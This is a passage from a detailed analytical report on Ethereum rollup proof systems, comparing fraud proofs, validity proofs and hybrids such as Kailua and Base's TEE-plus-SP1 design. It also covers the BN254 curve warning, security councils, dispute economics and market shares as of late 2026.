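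Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about the code, could rule out many of these bugs. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified SP1's constraints for all 62 core RISC-V instructions. Gunton examined the work and counted complete, correct proofs for 51:

| Type of instruction | Claimed | Complete and correct |
|---|---|---|
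| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 |
| Jumps, branches and related instructions | 10 | 7 |
| Memory | 11 | 4 |

Because of a copying error, one theorem assumed that the same entry was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof checker accepted the theorem even though it established nothing. The theorems for four instructions that load two or four bytes from memory described loading only one byte. The constraints behind the contradictory theorem were correct, and verifying 51 instructions is still useful. But each theorem covers a single step of the machine. The proofs assumed that the steps fit together and that memory returns what the program last wrote there. They also did not cover the parts of SP1 where the recursion and Rust verifier flaws occurred.

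Dispute systems have bugs as well. Optimism opened its fraud proofs to everyone in June 2024 and restricted them to approved parties again two months later, after audits found vulnerabilities. But dispute systems have less code to get right. The contract has to execute one simple instruction correctly, whereas a proof system needs constraints for every instruction, a low-degree test, recursion and usually a wrapper. A bug in a dispute system also generally leaves several days in which someone might notice the false root, while with a pure validity proof, an attacker can withdraw the money as soon as the contract accepts the forged proof.

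### Quantum computers and the BN254 curve

A sufficiently large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break elliptic-curve cryptography and recover the setup secret behind Groth16 and PLONK. Its owner could then forge proofs. Hash functions are much less vulnerable. The best general quantum attack cuts the number of steps needed to find a matching input to roughly its square root, and designers can compensate with longer hashes.

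What counts is therefore how a system commits to its data. STARKs and sumcheck-based systems with hash-based commitments should survive, and pairing-based systems won't. One elliptic curve anywhere in the design can be enough to spoil this. Teixeira and the co-author list SP1 Hypercube as vulnerable although it commits with hashes, probably because SP1 uses a curve to keep memory consistent between shards. An interactive dispute needs only hashes. (Ethereum's own signatures use elliptic curves, but rollups of both kinds depend on those.)

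An attacker can store an encrypted message today and decrypt it in ten years, but a forged proof is useful only while some contract still accepts that type of proof. Operators can therefore wait to switch proof types until shortly before an attack becomes practical, if they can tell when that is.

This became much harder to judge in December 2026. On 2 December, three US government bodies urged organisations to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography, though officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Baird, 2026, *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*). Four days later, the Ethereum Foundation warned that the BN254 curve was unsafe against today's ordinary computers. The foundation considers Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe, according to Abrams (2026) in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*.

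White notes in *Assume it's cooked* that the advisory said BN254 "should now be treated as insecure" but didn't describe the weakness or give the cost of an attack. Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, saw a "material chance" that somebody could use one forged proof to empty Tornado Cash, a privacy tool holding about $491 million, and spend far less than that sum doing it. Cryptographers had already lowered their estimates of the curve's strength from 128 bits to roughly 100 after an improved attack in 2016, but breaking 100-bit security would still be far out of reach.

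This is serious for ZK rollups because most wrappers, including SP1's, use BN254. They use it because Ethereum has had built-in operations for the curve since 2017, which make a Groth16 proof cheap to check. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026), a machine-written news report, names certain rollups and bridges among the systems affected. An attacker who can forge the wrapper doesn't need to break the STARK inside it, because the contract checks only the wrapper. Many rollups also share the same wrapper. L2BEAT lists Base, Mantle, Celo, X Layer and Morph as users of one on-chain verifier, so a single break could expose several of them at once.

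Operators could move to another curve, such as BLS12-381, which also supports pairings. Ethereum's validators sign with it, and Ethereum has had built-in operations for it since 2025. The foundation says Ethereum itself is safe, which suggests that its warning doesn't cover BLS12-381, although a quantum computer would break that curve too.

They could also drop the wrapper and let the contract check the STARK directly, as Starknet has long done. At 16 gas per byte, posting a 300 KiB proof takes about 4.9 million gas, 18 times the gas needed to check a Groth16 proof. At the prices in the earlier example, that is about $15, plus the cost of checking the proof. A rollup that posts one proof an hour could afford this, so the wrapper looks more like a convenience than a necessity. The expense would be much greater for a rollup that posts a proof every few minutes.

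Until they switch, many ZK rollups have some protection because only approved operators can submit proofs. A safety delay also helps by giving somebody time to freeze the contract.

### Who can override the contract

In both kinds of rollup, the power to change the contracts usually belongs to a security council, a committee whose members jointly hold the keys. Scroll's council carried out an emergency upgrade in May 2025 to fix a bug in OpenVM, and ZKsync Era's can freeze the chain. The power to upgrade would also let a dishonest council, or a thief with enough of its keys, install a contract that pays out all the rollup's funds, without defeating a fraud proof or forging a validity proof.

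On Base, an upgrade requires approval from eight of the eleven Security Council members and three of the six signers in a group controlled by Coinbase. Together they can replace any of the contracts, and the change takes effect at once, so users who object have no time to leave. In June 2026, the council approved a change to the verifier on the 22nd, Coinbase approved it on the 23rd, and it took effect 43 minutes later.

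L2BEAT's criteria call for a council threshold above 75%. The council's threshold of eight of eleven is 72.7%, and Base gets 75% by counting Coinbase as a twelfth member. The council's independence matters at least as much. Six of its members are organisations, and five of those run projects in Base's ecosystem. Two of the five individuals used to work for Coinbase or on Base. Neither side can upgrade the contracts alone, but three of twelve signers in another group can pause withdrawals for about three months.

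Let p be the yearly chance that the proof or dispute system fails, and c the yearly chance that the committee does. If either failure can empty the contract, the total risk to users is roughly p + c. With c at one in a thousand, raising a sound proof system from 100 to 128 bits of security makes no noticeable difference. L2BEAT rates Base at Stage 1 because users could still get out if the operators turned malicious and the council disappeared, but that test doesn't cover a malicious council.

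Removing the committee or limiting its powers makes flaws harder to fix. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so nobody can repair them now that BN254 is suspect, and the foundation could only advise users to withdraw over the following weeks. A rollup with a council can replace its verifier in a day. But Stage 2, L2BEAT's highest rating, allows a council to intervene immediately only when the contract itself can detect the error, for example because it has accepted two contradictory proofs. Users must get at least 30 days to leave before any other upgrade. That delay would apply to an upgrade prompted by a warning about a curve if no forged proof had yet appeared on the chain.

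## Hybrids of the two designs

Some rollups combine both designs. With ZK fraud proofs, the contract accepts roots by default, as on any optimistic rollup, but a single cryptographic proof settles a dispute. This removes the need to search on Ethereum for the false step. Developers of these systems promise the low running cost of fraud proofs and much quicker disputes. Other hybrids use two unrelated proof systems and pay withdrawals sooner if both support the same root.

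### Kailua and OP Succinct Lite

In Kailua, a proposer publishes commitments to intermediate states along with the final root. RISC Zero's *Design Overview* gives the example of a proposal for 64 blocks with a commitment after every eighth block. If Dan posts a false proposal, Carol challenges it indirectly by posting her own proposal for the same blocks before the challenge window closes. The contract treats the contradiction as a dispute.

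Anyone can now see where the two lists first differ, so bisection is unnecessary. If Carol and Dan agree on the state after block 24 but not after block 32, someone only has to prove what happens in blocks 25 to 32. The proof eliminates Dan's proposal, or both proposals if both are false. Neither proposal can become final until someone submits the proof, which anyone can do at any time. Once Carol has posted the true root, none of Dan's false ones can become final by default, however many he adds.

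According to RISC Zero's handbook *Kailua*, submitting a fault proof costs 415,000 to 470,000 gas. Someone can also submit a validity proof of a whole proposal for about 375,000 gas, which makes the proposal final immediately and eliminates all rival proposals. *Kailua* estimates that proving the worst block of OP Mainnet would take 100 billion processor cycles and cost about $100. At the median price that Boundless later reported, it would cost $4.

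In Kailua, each participant makes one deposit, however many proposals it posts. Under bisection, a player can lose by answering too late, which doesn't prove dishonesty, so the contract needs a separate stake for each dispute. Boundless' *Introducing OP Kailua* explains that nobody loses a Kailua dispute by answering too late. The loser has provably posted a false claim, and the contract can eliminate its other false proposals at the same time.

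OP Succinct Lite, from Succinct, works differently. Li, in *Introducing OP Succinct Lite*, gives the example of a 12-hour window for challenges and a 24-hour window for proofs:

1. Dan posts a root with a bond.
2. Carol has 12 hours to post a bond against it. She needs neither a proof nor a root of her own.
3. Anyone then has 24 hours to prove that Dan's root is correct.
4. If a proof arrives, the prover gets Carol's bond and Dan keeps his. If none arrives, the contract discards the root and Carol gets Dan's bond.

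Nobody can prove a false root, so Carol wins by waiting and never has to run a prover. A proof is needed only when somebody challenges a true root or a proposer wants a root to become final early. Succinct's *fault proof architecture* allows early proofs but pays no reward for them.

| | Kailua | OP Succinct Lite |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a dispute | A contradictory proposal | A bond against the root |
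| What the proof covers | The first slice in dispute, or the whole proposal | The whole proposal |
| Deadline for the proof | None | For example, 24 hours |
| Outcome without a proof | Neither proposal becomes final | The challenger wins |
| Deposits | One per participant | One per proposal and one per challenge |

With OP Succinct Lite, Carol can defeat false roots cheaply, but she must put up a bond against each one. If Dan posts 100 false roots and each challenge requires a 5 ETH bond, she must lock up 500 ETH until the disputes end. A Kailua developer pointed out that older dispute systems have the same weakness. Kailua needs less capital but more proving, because removing a false proposal always takes a proof.

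The systems also fail differently when nobody can produce a proof. Suppose Dan fills a block with operations so slow to prove that no prover can finish. In OP Succinct Lite, he can then challenge the honest root, wait 24 hours, and collect the honest proposer's bond. Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game*, a specification that follows the same pattern, acknowledges that a valid claim and every claim built on it lose in this case. In Kailua, Dan would post a contradictory proposal and the dispute would stay open. In either system, he can't steal deposits from the bridge, but withdrawals stop until somebody improves the prover or changes the contract. Bisecting the dispute down to a single instruction avoids the problem because nobody has to prove the whole block.

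### Bisection off the chain

A prototype called *SI-RVP* keeps bisection but moves it off the chain. The challenger and the sequencer exchange signed messages until they have narrowed the dispute to one instruction, then both sign the result. They send only this result to Ethereum, followed by a Groth16 proof of the disputed instruction. In a single run on the Sepolia test network, the dispute took five transactions and 825,750 gas, including about 280,000 to submit the proof.

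The developers estimate that a full dispute under Optimism's on-chain procedure uses 10 to 15 million gas. But they base this on 73 moves at about 50,000 gas each, which is only 3.65 million, so the prototype's saving may be about fourfold instead of more than tenfold. Either way, the saving hardly matters at the gas prices in the earlier examples, where the prototype's dispute costs about $2.50 and one that uses 15 million gas costs $45.

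The developers estimate from a model that a dispute would take about 47 minutes. They keep the seven-day challenge window, so Alice wouldn't get her money sooner. The off-chain search also needs the liar's cooperation. If Dan refuses to sign, Carol has to fall back on a timeout. The Dave protocol also ends its search with a proof of one step, but it doesn't need the liar's cooperation because it keeps the search on the chain.

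The prototype in *SI-RVP* is far from ready for use. It supports 27 of about 50 instructions, so a dispute that ends on any other instruction cannot be settled with a proof. One party ran the Groth16 setup alone and could have kept the secret needed to forge proofs. The prototype uses BN254, a curve that the Ethereum Foundation has since called insecure. An earlier version of its contract read the proof's public values from the wrong positions, so it rejected every valid proof. The developers discovered this only when they tried to reproduce their own results.

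### The Cartesi researchers' objections

Teixeira and a co-author, whose employer Cartesi develops Dave, concluded that current designs for ZK fraud proofs don't live up to the slogan "best of both worlds". Their example is BOB, a rollup for Bitcoin-related assets that ran on Kailua. BOB produced a block every two seconds and posted a root every 12 hours, so each settlement covered 21,600 blocks. Commitments after every sixth block divided these into 3,600 slices. With a seven-day window, 14 settlements containing 50,400 slices were open at any time. A proposer had to deposit 0.5 ETH.

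BOB stopped using Kailua on 16 September 2026, when it moved to a system in which only approved parties can propose and challenge, according to L2BEAT's *BOB*. L2BEAT adds that disputes can't work in the new system because the contract refers to an outdated version of the rollup's program. The example still shows how to calculate what an attack on Kailua would cost.

In *The Easiest Path to ZK for OP chains*, Boundless advertises finality "down to 3 hours" for Kailua's hybrid mode. The Cartesi researchers object that the challenge window has to allow for a week of censorship, however short the disputes are. Sergey, an L2BEAT researcher, agreed in a reply, and the Kailua developer also replied but did not contest this point. RISC Zero even tells rollups in its handbook to keep their existing window, because Kailua still lacks a planned feature that would extend the window when Ethereum is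 congested. The objection is sound, since ZK fraud proofs shorten disputes but most withdrawals never involve one.

#### Forcing proof of everything

The researchers' most important argument concerns liveness. Dan could post 3,600 false proposals for every settlement, each under a different name and with its first error in a different slice. To refute them all, Carol would have to prove the entire rollup. At $0.33 per block, proving the 14 open settlements would cost her about $100,000. With one machine taking 3.5 minutes per block, she would need about two years (the researchers say one year). The false roots wouldn't become final, but the true ones would be delayed until she finished.

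The Kailua developer answered that bonds are larger than proving costs, so Carol can use each bond she wins to pay for more proofs. BOB's figures support this. At $3,000 per ETH, a bond is worth $1,500, while a slice of six blocks costs about $2 to prove. Kailua divides a forfeited bond between the prover and the winning proposer and burns the rest. If the prover gets a third, or $500, one refutation pays for 250 more, and Carol could afford to prove all 50,400 slices by the third round. She would need prompt payouts and enough provers to hire.

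The attack would also cost Dan far more than Carol. If the contract burns half of each bond, as the researchers recommend, he loses about 12,500 ETH a week by their calculation, or $37.5 million, to impose costs of $100,000.

Sergey agreed that an attacker can force everything to be proved and called this the biggest challenge for such systems. He considered it manageable as long as the attacker's bond exceeds the cost of proving the disputed batch, since a defender can hire provers. OP Succinct Lite could meet this condition for a rollup like BOB. Proving a 12-hour batch would cost about $7,100, and even a bond of 5 ETH, the low end of Li's range, is worth $15,000.

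The Cartesi researchers replied, correctly, that hiring provers still requires a supercomputer somewhere. A defender under Dave can use a laptop, but a defender under Kailua needs access to roughly the proving capacity of a ZK rollup, at least during an attack, and that requirement grows with the rollup's throughput. But Dan has to burn hundreds of dollars for every dollar Carol spends, so it's misleading to describe this mainly as a problem of cost.

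The researchers also argue that a rollup under attack pays for validity proofs without getting fast finality. A developer of Facet, a small rollup that uses a variant of OP Succinct Lite, disagreed. On Facet, anyone can either post a root with a bond and wait out the challenge window, or post a validity proof without a bond, which allows immediate withdrawals. The validity proof also settles every open dispute about the same block. An attacker who forces Facet to prove everything therefore makes it operate as an ordinary ZK rollup during the attack.

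This answer also applies to Kailua, which accepts validity proofs too. Carol can settle with one validity proof of the correct proposal instead of 3,600 separate refutations. This takes about the same amount of proving, uses far less gas, and ends the wait. The researchers responded that users still have to choose between paying more for fast finality and waiting longer for cheaper finality, and the Facet developer accepted this. The hybrids therefore don't deliver finality that is both fast and cheap, but an attack doesn't leave users with the disadvantages of both designs either.

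The Facet developer also questioned the comparison with Dave. Security councils can override deployed dispute systems, including Arbitrum's, so none of these systems yet depends on just one honest participant. The researchers answered that a rollup can never safely remove its council unless its underlying protocol can withstand a powerful attacker. Both points are fair, since the developer was describing the protection users have today and the researchers were describing what a protocol would need without a council.

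#### Who collects the bond

Carol's finances depend on winning the bonds, but the researchers argue that she may never receive them. Dan can prepare a refutation of his own false proposal before he posts it. He then waits for Carol to prove the fault and gets his refutation onto Ethereum just ahead of hers. He recovers his bond, and Carol has paid for a useless proof. A proof can name who should receive the reward, which prevents Dan from copying Carol's proof but not from submitting his own.

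He can even reduce the computation his own proof needs by putting the first error in a slice that takes a lot of computation to prove and a second error in one that takes little. Carol has to refute the first error, while he refutes the second. A contract can prevent this by paying only for a refutation of the first error, but then it can't pay until the dispute is over.

The same trick works against OP Succinct Lite with the roles reversed. Dan challenges Carol's true root, waits for her to start proving it, and submits his own proof before she submits hers. The contract pays the challenge bond to the prover, so Dan gets his bond back.

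Burning part of the bond makes these attacks expensive. The researchers regard a 100-to-1 advantage for the defender as the minimum, which requires a bond of 200 times the proving cost if the contract burns half of it. For one of BOB's slices, that bond would be about $400, and BOB's actual deposit was nearly four times as large. At 400 times the throughput, a slice would cost about $800 to prove, so the bond would have to be about $160,000. The researchers give $26,000, which fits a slice of one block instead of six. The defence is therefore adequate for a rollup of BOB's size, but on a much busier one the bond would exclude many honest proposers.

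Sergey thought it unreasonable to assume that one attacker controls the order of Ethereum's transactions. The researchers pointed out that anyone who can censor Carol's transaction for a week can also put another one ahead of it. Weaker attackers can often get ahead of a transaction too, by paying a higher fee, so the problem doesn't depend on control of Ethereum.

Honest provers can also waste work by racing for the same reward, as on a ZK rollup. The researchers calculate that the waste grows with the number of provers, even when each takes part only some of the time. Their equation seems to contain a mistake, because it averages the cost over all provers but counts the reward only for those who take part. Once corrected, it shows that the number of proofs depends only on the size of the reward. If the reward is twice the cost of a proof, about 1.6 provers take part on average, whether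 ten or a thousand are available, and about one time in five nobody does. Larger rewards make this less likely but lead to more duplicate proofs.

RISC Zero has since documented a permit system that addresses the race. A prover locks up collateral before starting work, and for a limited time the reward belongs to that prover, no matter who submits the proof. If the permit expires before a proof arrives, the prover can lose the collateral, and the contract offers more permits than before. The security firm Veridise audited the system and found that somebody could spot a proof on its way to Ethereum, quickly buy a permit, and take the reward (Gonzalez, Shishkin and Diamond, 2026, *Auditing Report*). The developers fixed this by adding a delay before a permit takes effect.

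The auditors still thought it was hard to ensure that provers get everything they expect. For example, Dan can apparently buy the first permit on his own false proposal. Carol can see in advance that she won't be paid, so she won't do unpaid work by accident, but she must either wait for the permit to expire or prove the fault at her own expense. Proving a slice costs her only $2, so this matters mainly if Dan does it thousands of times, and he loses the burned part of a bond each time.

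### Two proof systems for one root

Base used interactive fraud proofs until its Azul upgrade took effect on 26 May 2026. When it announced the replacement, Base said that the dispute contract was hard to maintain and that a fully played dispute required hundreds of ETH in bonds, which could strain honest challengers. Azul therefore requires a proof for every root before the challenge window opens.

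The proof usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE). Base's *Proof System* explains that the prover re-executes the blocks inside a Nitro Enclave in Amazon's cloud and signs the resulting root with a key that never leaves the enclave. This takes little more computation than running the blocks, but users have to trust Amazon's hardware and staff. Anyone can instead propose a root with a validity proof made by SP1, or add such a proof to a root that already has a TEE signature.

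| Proof behind the root | Wait after Azul | Wait after Beryl |
|---|---|---|
| TEE only | 7 days | 5 days |
| Validity proof only | 7 days | 5 days |
| Both | 1 day | 1 day |

If a root has only a TEE signature, a validity proof can overrule it. Each proposal covers 600 blocks and includes a root for every 30. A challenger who finds a false root proves the correct result for only those 30 blocks. The proof would cost about $8 at the price Boundless advertises for Base. If the challenge stands, the challenger gets the proposer's bond of 0.05 ETH, which is worth $150. Base's *Proof Contracts* specifies a seven-day wait after a challenge so that someone can refute the challenge if its proof is wrong.

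The contract can also detect a broken proof system. If it receives valid proofs from the same system of two different results for the same blocks, at least one result must be false, so the contract disables that system for all roots until Base upgrades or reconfigures the contracts. An honest prover can therefore stop a forger by proving the true result, without showing how the forgery worked.

#### Why few withdrawals take one day

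In announcing the Beryl upgrade of 25 June 2026, Base (2026) argued that the old seven-day window gave challengers time to play out a dispute, while the new one only has to leave time to detect and disable a faulty prover. This is a reasonable argument for a shorter window, since Dan now has to defeat a proof system before he can post a false root. But if he succeeds, Base still depends on a watcher noticing and getting a transaction onto Ethereum in time. L2BEAT still classes Base as an optimistic rollup.

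In the same announcement, Base said the one-day path was "rarely used" because of the cost of the validity proof. L2BEAT's October 2026 page, which includes changes from Base's later Cobalt upgrade, shows the same five-day and one-day waits. According to Base, the proposer still normally uses a TEE signature, and automatic validity proofs are only a future possibility.

This is understandable given the price. A validity proof for one proposal, which covers 600 blocks, costs about $162. But the contract must settle roots in order, and a new proposal arrives every 20 minutes, so Alice would also need proofs for about 288 earlier proposals from the previous four days. Those would cost about $46,700 in total, while receiving $1 million four days sooner is worth only $548 at 5% interest.

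Base could prove every root itself for about $11,700 a day. This would save users more than it cost once net withdrawals reached about $21 million a day. If most users already use liquidity providers, the providers would gain instead.

#### When a second system helps

A second proof system can make a rollup safer or less safe, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose each system has a 1% chance per year of accepting a false root, and a separate 1% chance of being unable to prove a true one when somebody needs it. If the failures are independent, the chances are:

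| Rule | A false root gets through | A true root gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Base requires proofs from both systems on its one-day path but accepts a proof from either on its five-day path. Without intervention, the slower path is therefore about twice as exposed to false proofs as a rollup with one system. The five-day wait has to offset this by giving defenders time to stop a false root. If they fail one time in a hundred, the risk falls from 1.99% to about 0.02%.

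If each system has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, requiring both reduces the risk a hundredfold, to 0.01%. But if a fifth of each system's failures come from a common cause that breaks both, there is a 0.2% chance of that happening and a total chance of about 0.21% that both fail. The second system then makes the rollup only about five times safer. Improving either system on its own would hardly help, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

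Bribing an Amazon employee doesn't help an attacker against SP1, and a missing constraint in SP1 doesn't affect the enclave. But the enclave and the proof system both have to execute the same rollup rules, and if they share code for this, a bug in it will make them agree on a wrong root. In December 2025, a bug in Kona, the program that computes the state of OP Stack rollups, forced BOB to replace its proof system's program and settle a root by hand. Another proof system running Kona would not have caught the error.

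Under Azul, the TEE path relied partly on zero-knowledge cryptography, because Base registered a new enclave by sending Ethereum a RISC Zero proof that Amazon had certified it. That cryptography came from a different supplier than the validity path's. L2BEAT records that the Cobalt upgrade removed this dependency, and the contracts now check the certificate directly. A group of signers controlled by Coinbase still decides which TEE provers are accepted, without the Security Council's approval.

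The suspected weakness in BN254 shows how the two systems could work together. Somebody who could forge SP1's wrapped proofs still couldn't use the one-day path, which also needs an enclave's signature. They could post a false root with a forged proof alone, but an honest prover would have five days to contradict it and disable the validity verifier. After that, the public would have no way to challenge a false enclave signature, so users would have to trust Amazon, the enclaves and Coinbase until Base installed a new verifier.

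A backup also has to be running. On 29 May 2026, three days after Azul, a fault in the enclaves halted new proposals and delayed withdrawals for a day and a half, according to Pingoru's *Base Mainnet Withdrawal Delay* (2026). The rules allowed anyone to continue with validity proofs. The very low probability of such an outage in the "either of two" row assumes that somebody runs the second system and is willing to pay for it.

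An audit contest held before the launch uncovered a bug that would have left Base with one working proof system and a backup that didn't work. Meadowlark14896 (2026), in *75230 bc medium zk prover service hardcodes default intermediate root interval 10*, reported that Base's prover service calculated a root every 10 blocks, while the contract required one every 30. For a disputed range of 30 blocks, the proof therefore committed to three roots, or 96 bytes, and the contract to one, or 32 bytes. Because the hashes didn't match, the contract would have rejected every challenge made with the service, even when the challenged root was false.

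According to another entry in the contest, published by Immunefi (2026), roots that could not receive a second proof would have waited six days longer than the fast path allows. The fault was in the prover service, so an outsider with corrected software could probably still have challenged a root. Nobody would have noticed the problem in normal operation, because a TEE signature alone is enough to post a root and challenges are rare. Operators can find such faults by posting false roots on a test network and checking that the contract rejects them. Kailua's software includes a command for this.

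## How far rollups have moved toward zero-knowledge proofs

In 2019, before the large rollups existed, StarkWare argued that validity proofs were safer than fraud proofs, allowed withdrawals about 1,000 times sooner (ten minutes instead of a week), and needed no more computation. It reasoned that an optimistic rollup might need 100 challengers who each re-run everything, while proving a computation took about 100 times as much work as running it. In the earlier formula, w and k would both be about 100.

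That estimate of k applied to the systems StarkWare was building, which mostly handled payments and trades. Their designers could choose hash functions that are quick to prove, and the one StarkWare used took only 20 times as long to prove as to compute. A rollup that runs existing Ethereum programs has to prove the ordinary hash functions those programs use. StarkWare acknowledged that people often put the overhead at 10,000 times. In response to the objection that only fraud proofs could support general Ethereum programs, StarkWare said only that it was optimistic.

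The main objection to ZK rollups was that they couldn't yet run general programs for the EVM, Ethereum's virtual machine. For this reason, a reply in the forum thread *A rollup-centric ethereum roadmap* concluded that "at present we have to work with the optimistic variety", which uses fraud proofs. In January 2021, Buterin's *An Incomplete Guide to Rollups* gave the same reason and added that each batch had a fixed cost of about 40,000 gas with fraud proofs and 500,000 with a validity proof. For a batch of 100 transactions, that is 400 and 5,000 gas per transaction, respectively. Buterin expected usage to be low at first, so few transactions would share the fixed cost.

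Vitalik Buterin predicted that in the short term, optimistic rollups would probably win for general-purpose programs, and ZK rollups for payments, exchanges and other specialised uses. In the medium to long term, he expected ZK rollups to win for all uses as the technology improved. He repeated the long-term forecast at a conference in Seoul in 2022, as The Block's *ZK-Rollups likely to be main Layer 2 solution for Ethereum* reports. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin says ZK-Rollups will be Ethereum’s main Layer-2 solution* quotes him as expecting all rollups to rely mainly on cryptographic proofs in about ten years, or around 2032.

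### Years without working fraud proofs

Arbitrum launched in August 2021 and Optimism in December, according to Blockworks' *So your layer-2 is ‘secured by Ethereum’*. Both presented themselves as secured by fraud proofs, but Optimism had no working system until 10 June 2024, when fraud proofs went live on OP Mainnet. Until then, it had a seven-day window during which a committee could upgrade the contracts if somebody noticed fraud, according to Blockworks' *Optimism’s permissionless fault-proof system is now on OP Sepolia*. BoLD opened Arbitrum's disputes to everyone in early 2025, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026).

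StarkWare predicted that thieves would break optimistic rollups once the rollups held substantial sums, because the cost of an attack doesn't grow with the prize. No such theft is publicly known, although Arbitrum One and Base have each held more than $10 billion. But the prediction is hard to judge, because committees could intervene throughout that time and the fraud proofs have never had to protect the money alone.

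ZK rollups didn't get rid of their committees any sooner than optimistic rollups did. Six of the eight rollups that Bankless listed as having reached L2BEAT's Stage 1 in 2025 were optimistic.

### The plans of Arbitrum and Optimism

In 2025, Tandem, the venture studio of Arbitrum's developer Offchain Labs, signed a one-year exclusive agreement with Succinct to build a zkVM for Arbitrum chains. Offchain Labs' chief executive, Steven Goldfeder, had previously called zero-knowledge technology uncompetitive in speed, cost and maturity. Blockworks' *Succinct ties up with Tandem* reports that he now thought this was starting to change. The agreement didn't commit Arbitrum One to anything. Goldfeder described the work as scaffolding and said adoption was up to Arbitrum's token holders and the operators of other chains that use its software. More than a year later, in October 2026, withdrawals from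 Arbitrum One still depended on BoLD and its challenge window.

Optimism made a firmer promise on 12 February 2026, when it named Succinct its first preferred provider and announced that validity proofs "will become canonical on the OP Stack", starting with OP Mainnet. Succinct expected OP Mainnet to integrate its software "in the coming months" and said the partnership would also give Base, Unichain and Ink a path to zero-knowledge proofs. Base left Optimism's group of chains on 4 March and deployed Succinct's proofs in its own mixed system in May, well ahead of OP Mainnet.

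Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026) describes two packages that Optimism released on 3 December. The first is a proposer, which posts a "super root", a single commitment to the states of one or more chains. If somebody challenges the root, the proposer can buy a proof from Succinct's network of provers and submit it before the deadline. The proposer defends only its own roots and those of designated addresses, and operators need a separate tool to challenge other people's roots. The second package contains the programs that SP1 proves.

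These tools are for ZK fraud proofs, although an operator can also request a proof for every root. That settles each root sooner but costs money every time. The tools fall short of the February announcement, which mentioned eliminating the challenge period.

Releasing the software also doesn't change how any chain handles withdrawals. Optimism's specification lists six types of dispute that an OP Stack chain can install. The chain's guardian, an account that can also pause the system, selects the type that withdrawals rely on. To switch, OP Mainnet would have to install the zero-knowledge type and its guardian would have to select it. Cryptured found no report of such a switch as of 8 December, and L2BEAT listed OP Mainnet under Optimism's interactive fraud proofs in May, so these presumably still secure its withdrawals.

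By default, the new dispute contract checks SP1's PLONK proofs, which use the BN254 curve. Three days after the release, the Ethereum Foundation called that curve insecure. Optimism designed the contract so that a chain can replace the verifier without rewriting the dispute rules, but a cautious operator would now want to replace it before switching to the new contract.

Mantle, which started as an optimistic rollup, has gone further than either and now requires an SP1 validity proof for its roots. With $1.3 billion in October, it is the largest rollup that relies on validity proofs.

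### Shares by proof type

On 25 October 2026, L2BEAT counted $30.98 billion on rollups. The table divides that total by proof system, using the types L2BEAT listed in May, updated for Base's new system. The last two columns include only tokens held by each rollup's own contract on Ethereum.

| Proof system | Rollups | Total value | Share | Held by the contract | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (enclaves and validity proofs) | Base | $15.00 billion | 48% | $2.74 billion | 29% |
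| Interactive fraud proofs | Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet, Ink, Unichain, Arbitrum Nova | $12.34 billion | 40% | $4.55 billion | 47% |
| Validity proofs | Mantle, Lighter, Starknet, Linea, ZKsync Era and six smaller ones | $3.45 billion | 11% | $2.28 billion | 24% |
| ZK fraud proofs | Morph, Facet | $0.16 billion | 0.5% | $0.01 billion | 0.1% |

(Taiko Alethia, with $12 million, is missing because the May list didn't include it.)

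The amount held by the contract better shows what a proof system protects. The total also includes tokens that companies issue directly on the rollup and tokens that arrive through other bridges, which depend on the issuer or the other bridge. Validity proofs do twice as well when only the contract's holdings are counted, though nearly half of their $2.28 billion is on one exchange, Lighter.

L2BEAT classifies Base as optimistic because its contract can accept a root without a validity proof and leaves time to challenge it. Morph is optimistic for the same reason, even though a zero-knowledge proof settles its disputes. Under this classification, optimistic rollups hold 89% of the total value. Counting Base as a ZK rollup because it uses SP1 would raise the ZK share from 11% to 60%.

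Other sources measure "value locked", which usually means money that users have deposited in applications such as lending markets, whereas L2BEAT also counts tokens sitting in wallets. The Block's *Ethereum L2 ecosystem loses momentum as TVL drops to 2-year low* (2026) put the value locked in Ethereum's layer 2 networks, which include rollups, at about $5 billion in July, 96% of it on optimistic rollups. The remaining 4% is about $200 million, less than Lighter alone held in May, so the count evidently leaves Lighter out. For Base, The Defiant cited $4.38 billion from the data site DefiLlama around the launch of Azul, while L2BEAT had listed $12.45 billion earlier that month.

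ZK rollups are far ahead in activity. L2BEAT's list for May shows them handling 85% of about 1,176 user operations per second over the previous day. Almost all of the ZK operations were on Lighter, an exchange that processed 983 per second. Without Lighter, the ZK share was under 7%. Buterin's short-term forecast therefore looks accurate, because the busiest ZK rollup by far is an exchange and most general-purpose activity is on optimistic rollups.

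These figures give less support to his long-term forecast. Between May and October, the share of total value on rollups with validity proofs went from 11.6% to 11.1%. Excluding Mantle and Lighter, the value on these rollups fell by 40%, from $1.78 billion to $1.07 billion. Arbitrum One lost 36% over the same months, so the decline was hardly specific to rollups with validity proofs, but Base grew by 20%. The big change was that Base, which already had much of the money, replaced its proof system, not that users moved their money to ZK rollups.

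### Why developers are adopting the proofs

Falling prices help explain the move toward zero-knowledge proofs, but Base and Optimism have mostly designed their systems to avoid paying for them. Base rarely uses a validity proof, and Optimism's proposer can wait for a challenge before buying one. Proofs are now cheap enough to use when needed, which doesn't require prices as low as proving every batch would.

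zkVMs that run existing code removed the obstacle that had held back general-purpose ZK rollups in 2021. They also help to explain why OP Stack chains moved first. In June 2026, Optimism's *kona-client Releases* described a version of Kona, which SP1 can also run, as the primary program for the stack's interactive fraud proofs. Arbitrum has different software, which may be why its developers wanted a zkVM tailored to it.

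Announcements tend to emphasise fast withdrawals. Optimism mentions market makers, corporate treasuries and custody firms, which may well care more about a week's delay than Alice does. But the evidence that they will pay to avoid it is weak. Base has offered a one-day withdrawal option since May, and its customers have rarely used it. Liquidity providers already give ordinary users a faster way to withdraw.

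Base's wish to operate without a committee better explains its design. Base relied on centralized safeguards in case challengers couldn't fund every dispute, but it didn't consider them a long-term solution. It also wants to reach Stage 2, which it says technically requires the ability to detect and handle bugs onchain. Its combination of proof systems is meant to provide that ability.

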